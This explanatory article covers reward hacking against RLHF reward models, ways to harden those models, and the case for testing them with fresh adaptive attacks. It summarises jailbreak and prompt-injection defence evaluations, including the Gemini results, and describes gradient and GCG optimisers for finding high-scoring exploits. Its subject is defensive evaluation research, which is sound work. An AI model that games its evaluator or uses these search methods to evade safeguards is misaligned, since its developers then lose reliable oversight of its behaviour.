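# Re-attacking a hardened reward model: why robustness to optimisation is tested with a fresh adaptive attack

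## Reward models, the optimisation they face, and what hardening means

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number estimating how good the response is. Developers of language models need these estimates because people cannot grade every response that a training run produces. Instead, people compare a sample of responses, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions are then used in place of theirs. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) mentions two further uses, selecting training data and moderating a finished model's outputs.

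A reward model's score is only an estimate of a response's quality. Training a language model to raise that score produces better responses, but eventually also responses that score well because of the reward model's mistakes. Researchers call this reward hacking, or over-optimisation when they mean the stage at which the score keeps rising but true quality does not. Hardening a reward model means changing it, or the training around it, so that known exploits no longer earn high scores. Judging whether hardening has worked requires knowing where the mistakes come from and what brings them out.

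### Learning a score from comparisons

Reward models are usually trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with an annotator marking the better response in each pair. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method many later developers followed, used about 33,000 prompts for this step, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

To get from choices to scores, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every response a score $r$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers response $i$ to response $j$ at

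$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training then makes the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. For a prompt $x$ with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$, this means minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

Suppose the model scores the chosen response 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the model assigns a probability of 0.82 to the annotator's choice, and the loss is 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70, and the update would raise the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's about four and a half times as strongly. Adding 10 to both scores would change nothing, because the formula uses only their difference. A score therefore has no absolute meaning, and no score is high enough to be suspicious on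 its own.

A reward model is usually an existing language model with a small linear layer, the reward head, on top. The language model turns the prompt and response into a vector $h$, and the head computes $r = w^\top h + b$. Two of the hardening methods below depend on this structure.

The reward model's training loss uses only responses that annotators compared. The model's scores for all other responses are extrapolations, which may or may not be accurate.

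### What developers do with the score

The language model that writes the responses is called the policy. In RLHF, developers train it to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the model it started from. The second term is a penalty for drifting. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the policy comes to favour responses that the starting model would seldom write. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of drift. The reason for charging it is that the starting model's responses tend to resemble the ones annotators compared, so the score deserves more trust there.

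In practice the policy generates several responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the update makes responses that score above the group's average more probable and the others less so. A response's advantage is its score minus that average. At the exact optimum of this process, each response's original probability would be multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. With $\beta = 0.5$, a response that the reward model overrates by two points would become about 55 times more probable relative to an equally good response that it scores correctly. So the penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it treats deserved and undeserved points alike. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, 2022) tested whether the penalty helps, using a "gold" reward model as the measure of true quality. In that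 set-up, the penalty raised the trained reward model's score attainable at a given divergence but did not measurably improve gold reward.

Best-of-*n* selection is a simpler way to optimise against the reward model's score. The policy generates $n$ responses, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The optimisation gets stronger as $n$ grows, even though no weights change.

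People who probe reward models for weaknesses often search directly for inputs with high scores, so that they don't have to train a policy. They might search over fluent text, any sequence of tokens, or any vector that could replace a token's internal representation.

### Why optimisation finds errors that a test set misses

Some optimisation against an imperfect score helps. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labelers judged that lightly optimised models wrote better summaries. Thomas Coste and colleagues write in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) that training almost always improves the learned score, but improves human judgements only for an initial period, after which quality often regresses.

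Reward models are usually checked by their accuracy on held-out pairs, which can miss errors that matter under later optimisation. Suppose one response in ten thousand has a quirk that the reward model overrates enough to rank it above everything else. A test set of a thousand random responses has roughly a one in ten chance of containing the quirk, and a single occurrence would lower accuracy by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Best-of-*n* with $n = 10{,}000$ has a 63% chance of sampling the quirk, and selects it whenever it appears. Policy training eventually needs far fewer samples to produce the quirk, because each occurrence makes the next more likely.

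Selecting responses for high scores also selects for error, even where no such quirk exists. If the score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of any response's lead over the mean score is noise. Selecting for higher scores therefore leads to larger overestimates of quality. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

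Optimisation also changes the kind of response the reward model has to score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward hacking as a distribution shift, in which the policy moves to regions that the preference data hardly constrain. For instance, if annotators tended to prefer longer answers, the policy can learn to write answers longer than any they saw. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) measured this shift's effect on a summarisation task. As ordinary training moved the policy away from its starting point, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses fell towards 50%, which is chance level. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns for this reason that accuracy on benchmark pairs can mislead when those pairs differ from the policy's own outputs.

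Ordinary accuracy partly predicts how well a reward model will work under optimisation. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped, optimised a policy against each, and used each reward model in turn as the true standard for the others. The rank correlation between accuracy and the success of the optimised policy was 0.75 under best-of-*n* and 0.61 under PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, but reward models of similar accuracy gave policies of quite different quality. Taking the test responses from the model about to be optimised did not reliably improve the prediction. This doesn't necessarily count against the distribution-shift account, because those responses came from the model before optimisation had changed it. The position of the test pairs in the quality ranking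 mattered more. The most informative pairs had a preferred response from near the top for PPO and from the middle for best-of-*n*, which optimises less strongly. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) goes further and argues that accuracy in the high-value region determines performance.

The amount of preference data sets a limit too. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one in a simplified world where responses have independent, normally distributed true quality with standard deviation $s$, each prompt makes a fraction $p$ of all responses relevant, and annotators supply $M$ comparisons. A policy within KL divergence $K$ of its starting point can then gain at most

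$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

in true quality, whatever the method of fitting the reward model. Beyond $K = \log(1+2pM)$, further drift cannot raise this ceiling, although the score may well keep climbing. The logarithm is unforgiving. With $p = 0.01$, 300,000 comparisons support a divergence of about 8.7, and doubling that would take some 1.8 billion. Real responses resemble one another in ways that the single parameter $p$ hardly captures, so these figures are only illustrative. The general form did fit the authors' experiments closely, with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard.

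### An adversary without intent

In computer security, an adversary is anyone who chooses a system's inputs based on its weaknesses. A policy under optimisation fits that description even if it has no intent to deceive. Best-of-*n* is the clearest case, because the frozen model only samples responses at random, yet picking the highest-scoring one still favours responses that the reward model overrates. In training, the update rule raises the probability of responses that scored above average, so a policy can learn to pad its answers without any internal representation of the reward model or of the people whose judgement the reward model approximates.

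Some researchers think that capable models do acquire such representations. Wang, Tian and colleagues (*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, 2026) argue that training on harmless-looking shortcuts can teach a model to treat its evaluator as an object separate from the task. If so, the search for exploits would become more efficient. But the worst inputs are a concern even if this claim is wrong, because blind selection can find them too.

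Suppose one reward model confuses mediocre responses with slightly better ones in a tenth of all cases but orders the best responses correctly, while a second errs once in a million cases, by giving its highest score to nonsense. The second would do better on any ordinary test set, but the first would be much safer to optimise against hard. Robustness to optimisation therefore depends on the highest-scoring inputs that the optimiser can reach. A drift penalty, a small $n$ or a narrow search space may keep the worst inputs out of reach, but a stronger optimiser may still find them.

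### The main kinds of hardening

Adversarial training changes the reward model's training data. Developers look for bad responses that score well, add them to the preference data as the rejected half of new pairs, and train the model again. Bukharin and colleagues automate the search with a second policy trained to find such responses.

An ensemble replaces one reward model with several, trained with different random seeds or on different parts of the data. The policy's reward is the lowest of their scores, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. This helps when the models make different mistakes. In work that Ono and colleagues review, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues observed that policies still exploit a spurious feature when all the models favour it.

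Edits to the scoring layer leave the rest of the reward model alone. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, take pairs in which the reward model prefers a flawed response to a good one and average the difference between the two vectors $h$. Doing this for each type of flaw yields a handful of directions, and the method subtracts from the head's weights $w$ the part that lies along them:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w,$$

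where $P$ projects onto the space those directions span. At $\alpha = 1$ movement in that space no longer affects the score. The values that Liu and colleagues selected ran from 1.1 to 2.5, which turns the former bonus into a penalty. An exploit that works through other directions keeps its effect on the score.

Policy-side hardening changes the training and leaves the reward model as it is. The method of Ono and colleagues, Sign-Certified Policy Optimization, starts from the fact that the sign of a response's advantage decides whether the update makes the response more or less probable. It asks how far the head's weights would have to move before that sign flipped. For a linear head the answer is

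$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert},$$

the size of the advantage $A_j$ divided by the distance between the response's vector $h_j$ and the group average $\bar h$. A response that earns a small lead by being very unlike its neighbours has a small $\Delta_j$, so its score is fragile. The method multiplies each advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$, with $\epsilon$ set from the spread of $\Delta$ in the current batch. Take two responses with an advantage of 0.6, one at distance 2 from the average and one at distance 12. Their radii are 0.3 and 0.05. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ the first keeps two thirds of its weight, while the second gets a weight of −1, and the update pushes against it.

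On the summarisation task with a one-billion-parameter policy, this raised the share of summaries that the gold model preferred to human-written ones from 21% to 60%. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy from another model family showed no gain (66.0% against 66.9%). At a very low drift penalty, true quality collapsed with or without the method. Ono and colleagues also chose the settings of every method by its win rate under the gold model, whereas a developer outside the laboratory would need costly human judgement. The reward model has not changed, so a direct search over inputs would find the same exploits as before, and any test of this defence has to include the training procedure.

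### Fixed attacks and adaptive re-attacks

A fixed attack is a set of bad responses, or a list of tricks, that someone prepared before the hardening and replays unchanged afterwards. Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of this kind to test their edit. It holds 1,203 pairs, each with a good response and a flawed counterpart, and counts how often a reward model prefers the good one. Such a set is easy to reuse and tests every model on the same examples.

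An adaptive re-attack starts when the hardening is complete. Someone who knows how the defence works runs a new optimisation against the finished model, looking for any high-scoring bad response in the search space, including kinds that nobody had listed. A model can withstand the attack it was hardened against and still fail this test. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), researchers trained agents to defeat a fixed opponent in simulated robotics games, then fine-tuned the opponent against the agent that had beaten it. The opponent then withstood that agent, but when the researchers ran the same attack method again, they found a new agent to which it was vulnerable.

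## Why the attack has to come after the defence

Developers who have hardened a reward model are in the same position as the researchers who retrained the robotics opponent. Replaying the old exploits confirms that the change took effect, but someone has to run a new search against the finished model to learn whether other bad responses score well.

### What counts as a successful attack

Let $r$ be the reward model's score and $g$ the gold reward, the best available measure of true quality. For each prompt $x$, choose a reference response $y_0$, for instance the one that annotators preferred, and fix a search space $S(x)$ of responses that an attack may try. The exploits on that prompt are the responses that outscore the reference although they are worse:

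$$E_r(x) = \{\,y \in S(x) : r(x,y) > r(x,y_0)\ \text{ and }\ g(x,y) < g(x,y_0)\,\}.$$

An attack succeeds on $x$ if it finds a member of this set. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) use a similar criterion in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. Their attacker edits a response that annotators rejected, and succeeds if the edited version scores above the one they preferred. They favour this definition because anyone can check a ranking error, whereas there is no clear boundary around what counts as an undesirable chatbot output. The condition on $g$ guards against edits that improve the response and so deserve a higher score.

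The quantity of interest is the share of prompts on which an exploit exists,

$$V(r) = \Pr_x\big[E_r(x) \neq \varnothing\big].$$

Nobody can compute it directly. A 200-token response with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about ten million variants that differ in a single token, and the largest search that Tamber and colleagues ran on any one response scored about 131,000 candidates. Every practical test therefore tries some smaller set $T(x)$ from the search space and measures

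$$\hat V_T(r) = \Pr_x\big[E_r(x) \cap T(x) \neq \varnothing\big] \le V(r).$$

The inequality holds however the tester chose $T$, so a measured attack success rate is a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) makes this point about image classifiers. The average loss on a random test set is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss and becomes more precise with more data, but the loss measured under one particular attack is biased downwards, and more test images don't remove the bias. The paper calls the gap between true and measured risk the model's obscurity to that attack. A success rate near zero could therefore mean either that few exploits exist or that the attack is bad at finding them.

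### Who moves second

The bound applies to both a replay and a fresh attack. In a replay, $T$ was already fixed, and the developers knew it when they chose $r$. In a fresh attack, the optimiser scores candidates with the finished model and moves towards those that score higher, so $T$ depends on $r$.

Game theory has a standard inequality for this. Let $M(y,r)$ be the number of undeserved points that an attack $y$ earns from a reward model $r$. The attacker wants $M$ to be large and the developers want it small. Then

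$$\max_y \min_r M(y,r)\ \le\ \min_r \max_y M(y,r).$$

The attacker commits first on the left, and the developers commit first on the right. Whichever side moves second can respond to the other's choice, so it does at least as well as it would by moving first.

A replay tests the reward model against attacks chosen before it was hardened. In ordinary use the order is reversed, since developers finish the reward model and then train a policy against it or use it to pick the best of many samples. Tamber and colleagues accordingly describe the policy in RLHF as an adaptive adversary. A replay therefore tests the reward model under conditions it will not face in use.

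### Two defences that swap places

A small example shows how much the order can matter. Suppose a reward model gives five irrelevant features of a response 2.0, 1.8, 1.6, 1.4 and 1.2 points, and an attacker may use only one of them. The original attack used the first. Defence A removes the points for that feature only. Defence B halves the points for all five.

| | Original model | Defence A | Defence B |
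|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for feature 1 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Credit for feature 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Credit for feature 3 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Credit for feature 4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Credit for feature 5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| **Gain from the old attack** | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| **Gain from a fresh attack** | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

Replaying the old attack suggests that defence A succeeds completely and defence B only half succeeds. A fresh attack gains 1.8 points against A by switching to the second feature, but against B it can gain no more than the old attack's 1.0. B is therefore the better defence under the fresh attack, which reverses the ranking from the replay.

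Success rates can exaggerate the contrast further. Suppose that, counting only what the reward model judges correctly, the bad responses score below their references by a deficit spread evenly between 0 and 2 points. An attack succeeds when its gain exceeds the deficit. The attack succeeded every time against the original model. The replay now succeeds 0% of the time against A and 50% against B, while a fresh attack succeeds 90% of the time against A and 50% against B. Developers who ran only the replay would choose A and report that the success rate fell from 100% to 0%, when it actually fell only to 90%.

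The same numbers illustrate the inequality above. If the attack is fixed first, the developers can always reduce its gain to zero by choosing one credit to delete. But if the attacker chooses after the deletion, even the best deletion leaves a gain of 1.8 points.

A replay is a good guide when the known exploits are the only large ones. If the other four credits had been 0.3 points or less, for example, removing the first would have been the better defence by both tests. But developers seldom know whether other large exploits exist, and they would need a search to find out. The attacker's gain also depends on the restriction to one feature. An attacker who could combine all five would gain 6.0 points against A and 4.0 against B, compared with 8.0 against the original model, so any claim about a defence has to state the attacker's search space.

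Real defences can resemble either column. The HARVE edit to the scoring layer, for instance, works like defence A on any exploit outside the directions it removes. Adversarial training might teach the model to distinguish good responses from bad ones in general, as in B, or only to recognise the particular trick in its training data, as in A. The training procedure is the same in both cases, so the developers can't tell from it which of the two they have.

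### Why a replay resembles a training score

Developers usually harden a reward model on the same attacks they later replay, or on others from the same source. A low attack success rate on these examples is then much like a low training error, in that it shows the model has fitted its training data.

Holding out some of the old attacks for testing helps less here than it does with ordinary overfitting, because the held-out attacks came from the same search against the same old model and exploit the same mistakes. The test would show that the model generalises from some old attacks to others, whereas a new optimiser searches for responses unlike any of them.

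Selection adds a second distortion. Each response entered the attack set because it fooled the old model, so the success rate starts at 100% by construction. If a reward model overrates 1% of all bad responses, and retraining merely shifts its errors to an unrelated 1%, the success rate of the replayed attacks would drop from 100% to about 1%, although the new model has as many exploits as the old one. Real models' errors overlap more than that. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) notes that an input that fools one classifier often fools another with a different architecture and training set. The drop from selection alone would therefore be smaller than in the example, but probably not zero. Developers could estimate it by replaying the attacks on a control model, retrained with a new random seed and without hardening.

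### How image-classifier research reached this standard

Researchers on image classifiers learned this when many groups proposed defences against adversarial examples and others soon broke them. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that a person sees the same content but a classifier gives it the wrong label.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) contains the cleanest early comparison of a replayed attack with a fresh one. Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten of the methods they examined for detecting adversarial images. In one of these methods, developers train a classifier, generate adversarial images against it, give those images a new label, and train a second classifier on the enlarged dataset. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt this defence for handwritten digits. They then attacked the first classifier on new test images and gave the resulting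 images to the second, which flagged 98.5% of them. When they ran the same attack algorithm directly against the second classifier, it succeeded on every image, with alterations only about 10% larger on average than those needed against the first.

Both tests used the same algorithm, and only the model under attack changed. The images in the first test were new to the classifier, so the 98.5% is a held-out score of the kind described above, and it did not predict the result that followed.

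The next year, Uesato and colleagues retested defences that had looked strong in their original evaluations. The accuracy of one, which cleaned images before classification, fell from 75% to zero. They also describe a model that lost almost no accuracy to attacks carried over from another model but had zero accuracy under a direct attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradients that no longer guided an attack to the model's remaining errors. Athalye and colleagues circumvented six of these completely and the other partly.

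Later researchers adopted the definition of an adaptive attack that came out of this work. Athalye and colleagues define it as one "constructed after a defense has been completely specified", by an adversary who uses knowledge of the defence and is restricted only by the threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. If developers change the defence after the evaluation, an attack counts as adaptive only if it takes the new version into account. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to an evaluation on test data.

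An attack, like a test set, can't be reused as a test once developers have used its results to improve the model. Those results are then part of the training data, and a new attack is needed. The analogy is imperfect because an untouched test set gives an unbiased estimate of performance, whereas even a final adaptive attack gives only a lower bound on vulnerability. A poor attacker will therefore make the model look more robust than it is.

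One of the nine defences looked more robust than it was because its developers trained and tested it against the same attack. The defence combined adversarial training with an unusual encoding of pixel values, and the developers had written the attack specially for that encoding. The model kept 80% accuracy against their attack but 30% against a different one by Athalye and colleagues, under the same limit on alterations. A model trained adversarially without the encoding kept 47%, so the encoding had made the defence less robust while improving its reported score.

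Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims of two of the nine defences, both of which used forms of adversarial training. In the better known one, training creates new adversarial images against the current model at every step, so the model cannot learn to resist only a fixed set of attacks. That defence had in effect faced an attacker who moved second throughout its training. Its accuracy was 47%, far below the 80% originally reported for the pixel encoding.

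By 2019 several of these researchers had written guidelines based on their experience. Carlini and colleagues call resistance to non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient", and consider such evaluations of very limited use. They warn against testing only with attacks used in training, even the strongest known at the time, because the developers have tuned the defence against them. They also describe robustness as a negative goal. A defence is robust only if no attack works, so a single success refutes a claim of robustness, and experiments can support the claim only by failing to find a working attack.

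The guidelines also adopt Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works. A policy training against a reward model has not read a description of the defence, but one reason for the tester to use one is that it narrows the search. A training run may sample millions of responses and reinforce whatever scores well. A tester with far less computing time can make up some of the difference by looking where the defence is likely to be weak. Carlini and colleagues add that adversarial testing is useful even where there is no attacker. If someone trying to cause a failure can't do so, the failure probably won't happen by chance.

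One drawback of testing this way is that a knowledgeable attacker may find exploits that a policy held close to its starting point would never produce. The guidelines therefore require attackers to stay within the developers' stated threat model. For example, a high-scoring string of random tokens doesn't refute a robustness claim about fluent text, although it may still be worth knowing about.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences that had faced an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, and almost all of the developers had attempted an adaptive evaluation. Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented all thirteen and found that most added no robustness.

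The developers had attacked after defending, as the definition requires, but many had not met its other requirement, to use knowledge of the particular defence. They commonly took an attack that had defeated an earlier defence and ran it unchanged. In other cases the attack optimised a poor proxy for success, so even a perfect optimiser might have failed. Tramèr and colleagues designed replacement attacks that were simpler than the originals and used only known techniques, but no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. They conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

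Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, not at random, but they reported every defence on their initial list. The developers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the other did not reply. An adaptive evaluation by a defence's own developers was therefore probably weak evidence in 2020. Tramèr and colleagues say that some of the underlying techniques might still prove useful in another form, and the result does not rule that out.

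### The same contrast in language models

Early research on language models repeated the old mistakes. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reviews how developers test defences against jailbreaks, in which a user talks a model out of its rules, and prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in material the model will read. Most evaluations reused a fixed collection of known attacks or ran a generic optimiser with little compute. Nasr and colleagues consider these tests worse than those used in image classification a decade earlier.

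Nasr and colleagues chose twelve published defences of varied design and attacked each with methods adapted to it. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. One model, which its developers had fine-tuned to resist prompt injection, failed against 2% of the attacks in a fixed benchmark and 96% of the adaptive ones. The benchmarks varied between defences, following the original evaluations, so the success rates can't be used to rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues checked all successful attacks by hand, so errors in automatic scoring are unlikely to explain the difference between the original and adaptive results.

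An attack on one defence that relied on a hidden check succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the check and 95% of the time with full knowledge. Most of the attack's success therefore came from optimising against the defended system, and the rest from knowing the design. Nasr and colleagues also held a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences. On a subset of scenarios, the automatic search succeeded in 69% of cases and the human contestants, taken together, succeeded in all of them. Even a well-designed fresh attack thus missed almost a third of the vulnerable cases, so its success rate was only a lower bound on how vulnerable the defences were.

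None of the twelve defences was a reward model. The most similar were four detectors, which are classifiers that score a text as safe or suspicious. The attackers could query the detectors for their scores, and the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% against the fourth. There is no reason to expect the same percentages for reward models, which have to rank responses rather than only separate two classes. But in both cases, an optimiser is guided by the output of a fixed learned scorer.

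*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports both a replay of old attacks and a fresh attack on the same hardened model. Google DeepMind had fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on attacks generated by its automated tools. The team first replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0, and the success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. The team then let its attack tools optimise against Gemini 2.5 itself. In one scenario involving calendar entries, the strongest attack succeeded 94.6% of the time, compared with 100% on Gemini 2.0. Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated the model's robustness without this second test.

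The 18% and the 94.6% are not strictly comparable, because the replay covered more tools and more kinds of private data, and the higher figure is the best result of the best of three attack methods. A fairer measure is the average success rate across all six combinations of method and scenario that the team reported for both models, which fell from about 89% to 42%. Hardening helped, but unevenly and much less than the replay suggested. In the calendar scenario, one method's success rate fell from 98.6% to zero, while another's fell by only about five percentage points. All three methods had helped to generate the training data, so these figures do not show how the model would fare against a method the team had not used. The team also tested the model without the additional safeguards in Google's products.

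In more recent work, a fresh attack is routine. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trained a separate attacking model against each defended model, instead of giving all of them the same prompts. Each attacker was run on 85 harmful requests held out from its training, with 40 attempts at each. The paper reports results on the 15 requests used in training separately, because an attacker can overfit too. Replaying a fixed set of prompts would have taken a small fraction of that effort, which partly explains why fixed sets remain popular.

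A fresh attack doesn't always beat a replayed one. Shi and colleagues also tested eight defences around Gemini 2.0 with three attack methods each. They first replayed attacks optimised against the undefended model, then optimised fresh attacks against the defended one. The fresh attacks did at least as well in 16 of the 24 cases, and the replayed attacks did better in the other eight. Shi and colleagues suspect that in those eight cases the optimiser got poor guidance from the defended model, even though the model was still open to attack.

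If $\hat V_{\text{old}}$ and $\hat V_{\text{new}}$ are both lower bounds on the same vulnerability, a tester can combine them. Athalye and colleagues recommend running many attacks and recording the best one for each input, rather than the one with the best average. Suppose a replay succeeds on 10 prompts out of 100 and a new search succeeds on 30, with 5 prompts in common. Then at least 35 prompts are vulnerable, five more than the new search found alone. A tester can also include the old attacks among the new search's starting candidates. As long as the search keeps its best candidate, it will never do worse than the replay.

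## The optimisers used to attack a reward model

A fresh attack needs a way to move from one candidate response to a higher-scoring one. Testers mostly use four methods, which differ in how much of the reward model the tester needs to read and in which inputs each method can reach.

| Method | Access needed | Inputs within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on embedding vectors | Weights and gradients | Any vectors, including those that no text produces |
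| Gradient-guided token replacement | Weights and gradients | Any token sequence, usually unreadable |
| Relaxation of tokens to probabilities | Weights and gradients | Any token sequence, with optional pressure towards fluency |
| Policy training | Scores only | Whatever the policy can learn to write |

Whatever the method, the tester also has to keep the gold reward low. One way is to start from a bad response and allow only changes that can't repair it. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) do this in *Reward Under Attack* by adding optimised tokens to flawed maths solutions. Bukharin and colleagues instead train an attacking policy to find responses that the target model scores highly but other reward models don't. With a restriction like these, the optimiser can simply maximise $r(x,y)$.

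### Gradient ascent on embedding vectors

The first layer of a language model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with an embedding, a vector that often has several thousand entries. The later layers do ordinary arithmetic on these vectors. A tester who has the weights can therefore compute the gradient of the score, which gives its exact slope in every direction, and move the vectors uphill. Let $e$ be the embeddings of the starting response and $\delta$ the change to them. The attack repeats

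$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\big(\delta + \eta\,\nabla_\delta\, r(x, e+\delta)\big), \qquad \Pi_\epsilon(\delta) = \delta\cdot\min\{1,\ \epsilon/\lVert\delta\rVert_2\}.$$

The step size $\eta$ determines how far each step goes. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ keeps the result within distance $\epsilon$ of the starting response by shrinking $\delta$ whenever a step goes too far.

Suppose an embedding had only one entry, and moving it by $t$ changed the score by $3t - 5t^2$. The slope at the start is 3, so with a step size of 0.05 the first step moves $t$ to 0.15. The slope there is 1.5, and the next two steps move $t$ to 0.225 and 0.2625, approaching the peak at 0.3, where the gain is 0.45. If the tester had set $\epsilon = 0.25$, the projection would have stopped the search at 0.25, with a gain of 0.44.

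*Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) uses a limit of this kind to find changes to an instruction's embeddings that lower, rather than raise, a model's expected reward. No gradient passes through the reward, so the method samples several answers, compares their rewards, and estimates the gradient from how the change in the instruction affects the probability of each answer.

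The weakness of this attack is that the vectors it finds usually match no text. A policy can only output tokens, so if the nearest tokens in the example are at 0.2 and 1, it can't reach the peak at 0.3. A successful attack therefore shows that the reward model has errors near real text, but not that any response can trigger them.

A failed attack is also hard to interpret. With no limit on distance, the space of vectors includes the embeddings of every token sequence of the same length, so the best vector attack does at least as well as the best token attack. But gradient ascent may stop at a local maximum, so its failure is weaker evidence of robustness than it would be if it always found the global one. And if $\epsilon$ is smaller than the distance between neighbouring tokens, the attack never reaches a different token, so its failure is not evidence of robustness to attacks that replace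 tokens.

### Gradient-guided token replacement

A tester searching over real text has to swap one token for another, which can't be done in small steps. Gradients can still suggest which swaps to try. Looking up a token's row in the embedding table isn't differentiable, but *ADAPT* (2026) explains that multiplying the table by a one-hot vector (all zeros except for a one at the token's index in the vocabulary) gives the same result and does have a gradient. That gradient has an entry for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the response.

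Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used these entries to attack a news classifier that read text character by character. Applied to a reward model, their estimate of the effect of replacing token $a$ with token $b$ at position $i$ is

$$\hat\Delta_i(a \to b) = (e_b - e_a)^\top \nabla_{e_i} r(x,y),$$

the distance between the two embeddings multiplied by the slope of the score in that direction. One forward and one backward pass yield the estimates for all possible swaps. Measuring the effects exactly would take a separate forward pass for each swap, or some ten million for a 200-token response.

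The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same between the current token and the new one. In the example above, the slope at the start is 3, so the formula predicts a gain of 0.6 for the token at 0.2 and 3.0 for the token at 1. The true effects are a gain of 0.4 and a loss of 2.0, so the swap with the better estimate is actually the worse one. Gradient ascent on vectors avoids this mistake by moving a short way and measuring the slope again, which a token swap cannot do because there is no token in between. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which searches for tokens that language models handle badly, attributes the inaccuracy of such methods to distance. A first-order approximation is most reliable near the point where the gradient is taken, and replacement tokens are often far from it.

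Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, avoid much of this problem by using the estimate only to draw up a shortlist. At each step, their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), lists the most promising replacements for each position that may change, draws a random batch of swaps from these lists, runs the model on each, and makes the swap with the best measured result. In the example, both tokens would be on the shortlist, and the one at 0.2 would have the better exact score. GCG therefore only needs estimates good enough to put some useful swaps near the top of the lists.

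Seemingly small differences in an optimiser's design can greatly affect how often it succeeds. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, picks one position in advance and compares replacements only there, whereas GCG compares replacements across all positions with the same amount of computation. Zou and colleagues tested both on making a language model produce an exact target string. GCG succeeded in 88% of cases and AutoPrompt in 25%. Two other gradient methods, both described below, never succeeded, so someone who had tried only those two might have concluded that the model was robust.

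GCG can still miss exploits. It changes one token at a time, so it will struggle to find two changes that raise the score together but lower it separately. The published version also makes the best swap in each batch even if the result scores lower than the current text. A tester should therefore record the best text found at any step, as *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) does when it uses GCG to look for the prompt used to generate an image.

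Beam search keeps several partial edits at once, which makes it easier to find changes that work in combination. Ebrahimi and colleagues used it to fool their classifier on more than 90% of texts, even when counting only errors made with at least 90% confidence. The same search succeeded 69% of the time against a classifier trained on a faster, one-pass version of the attack.

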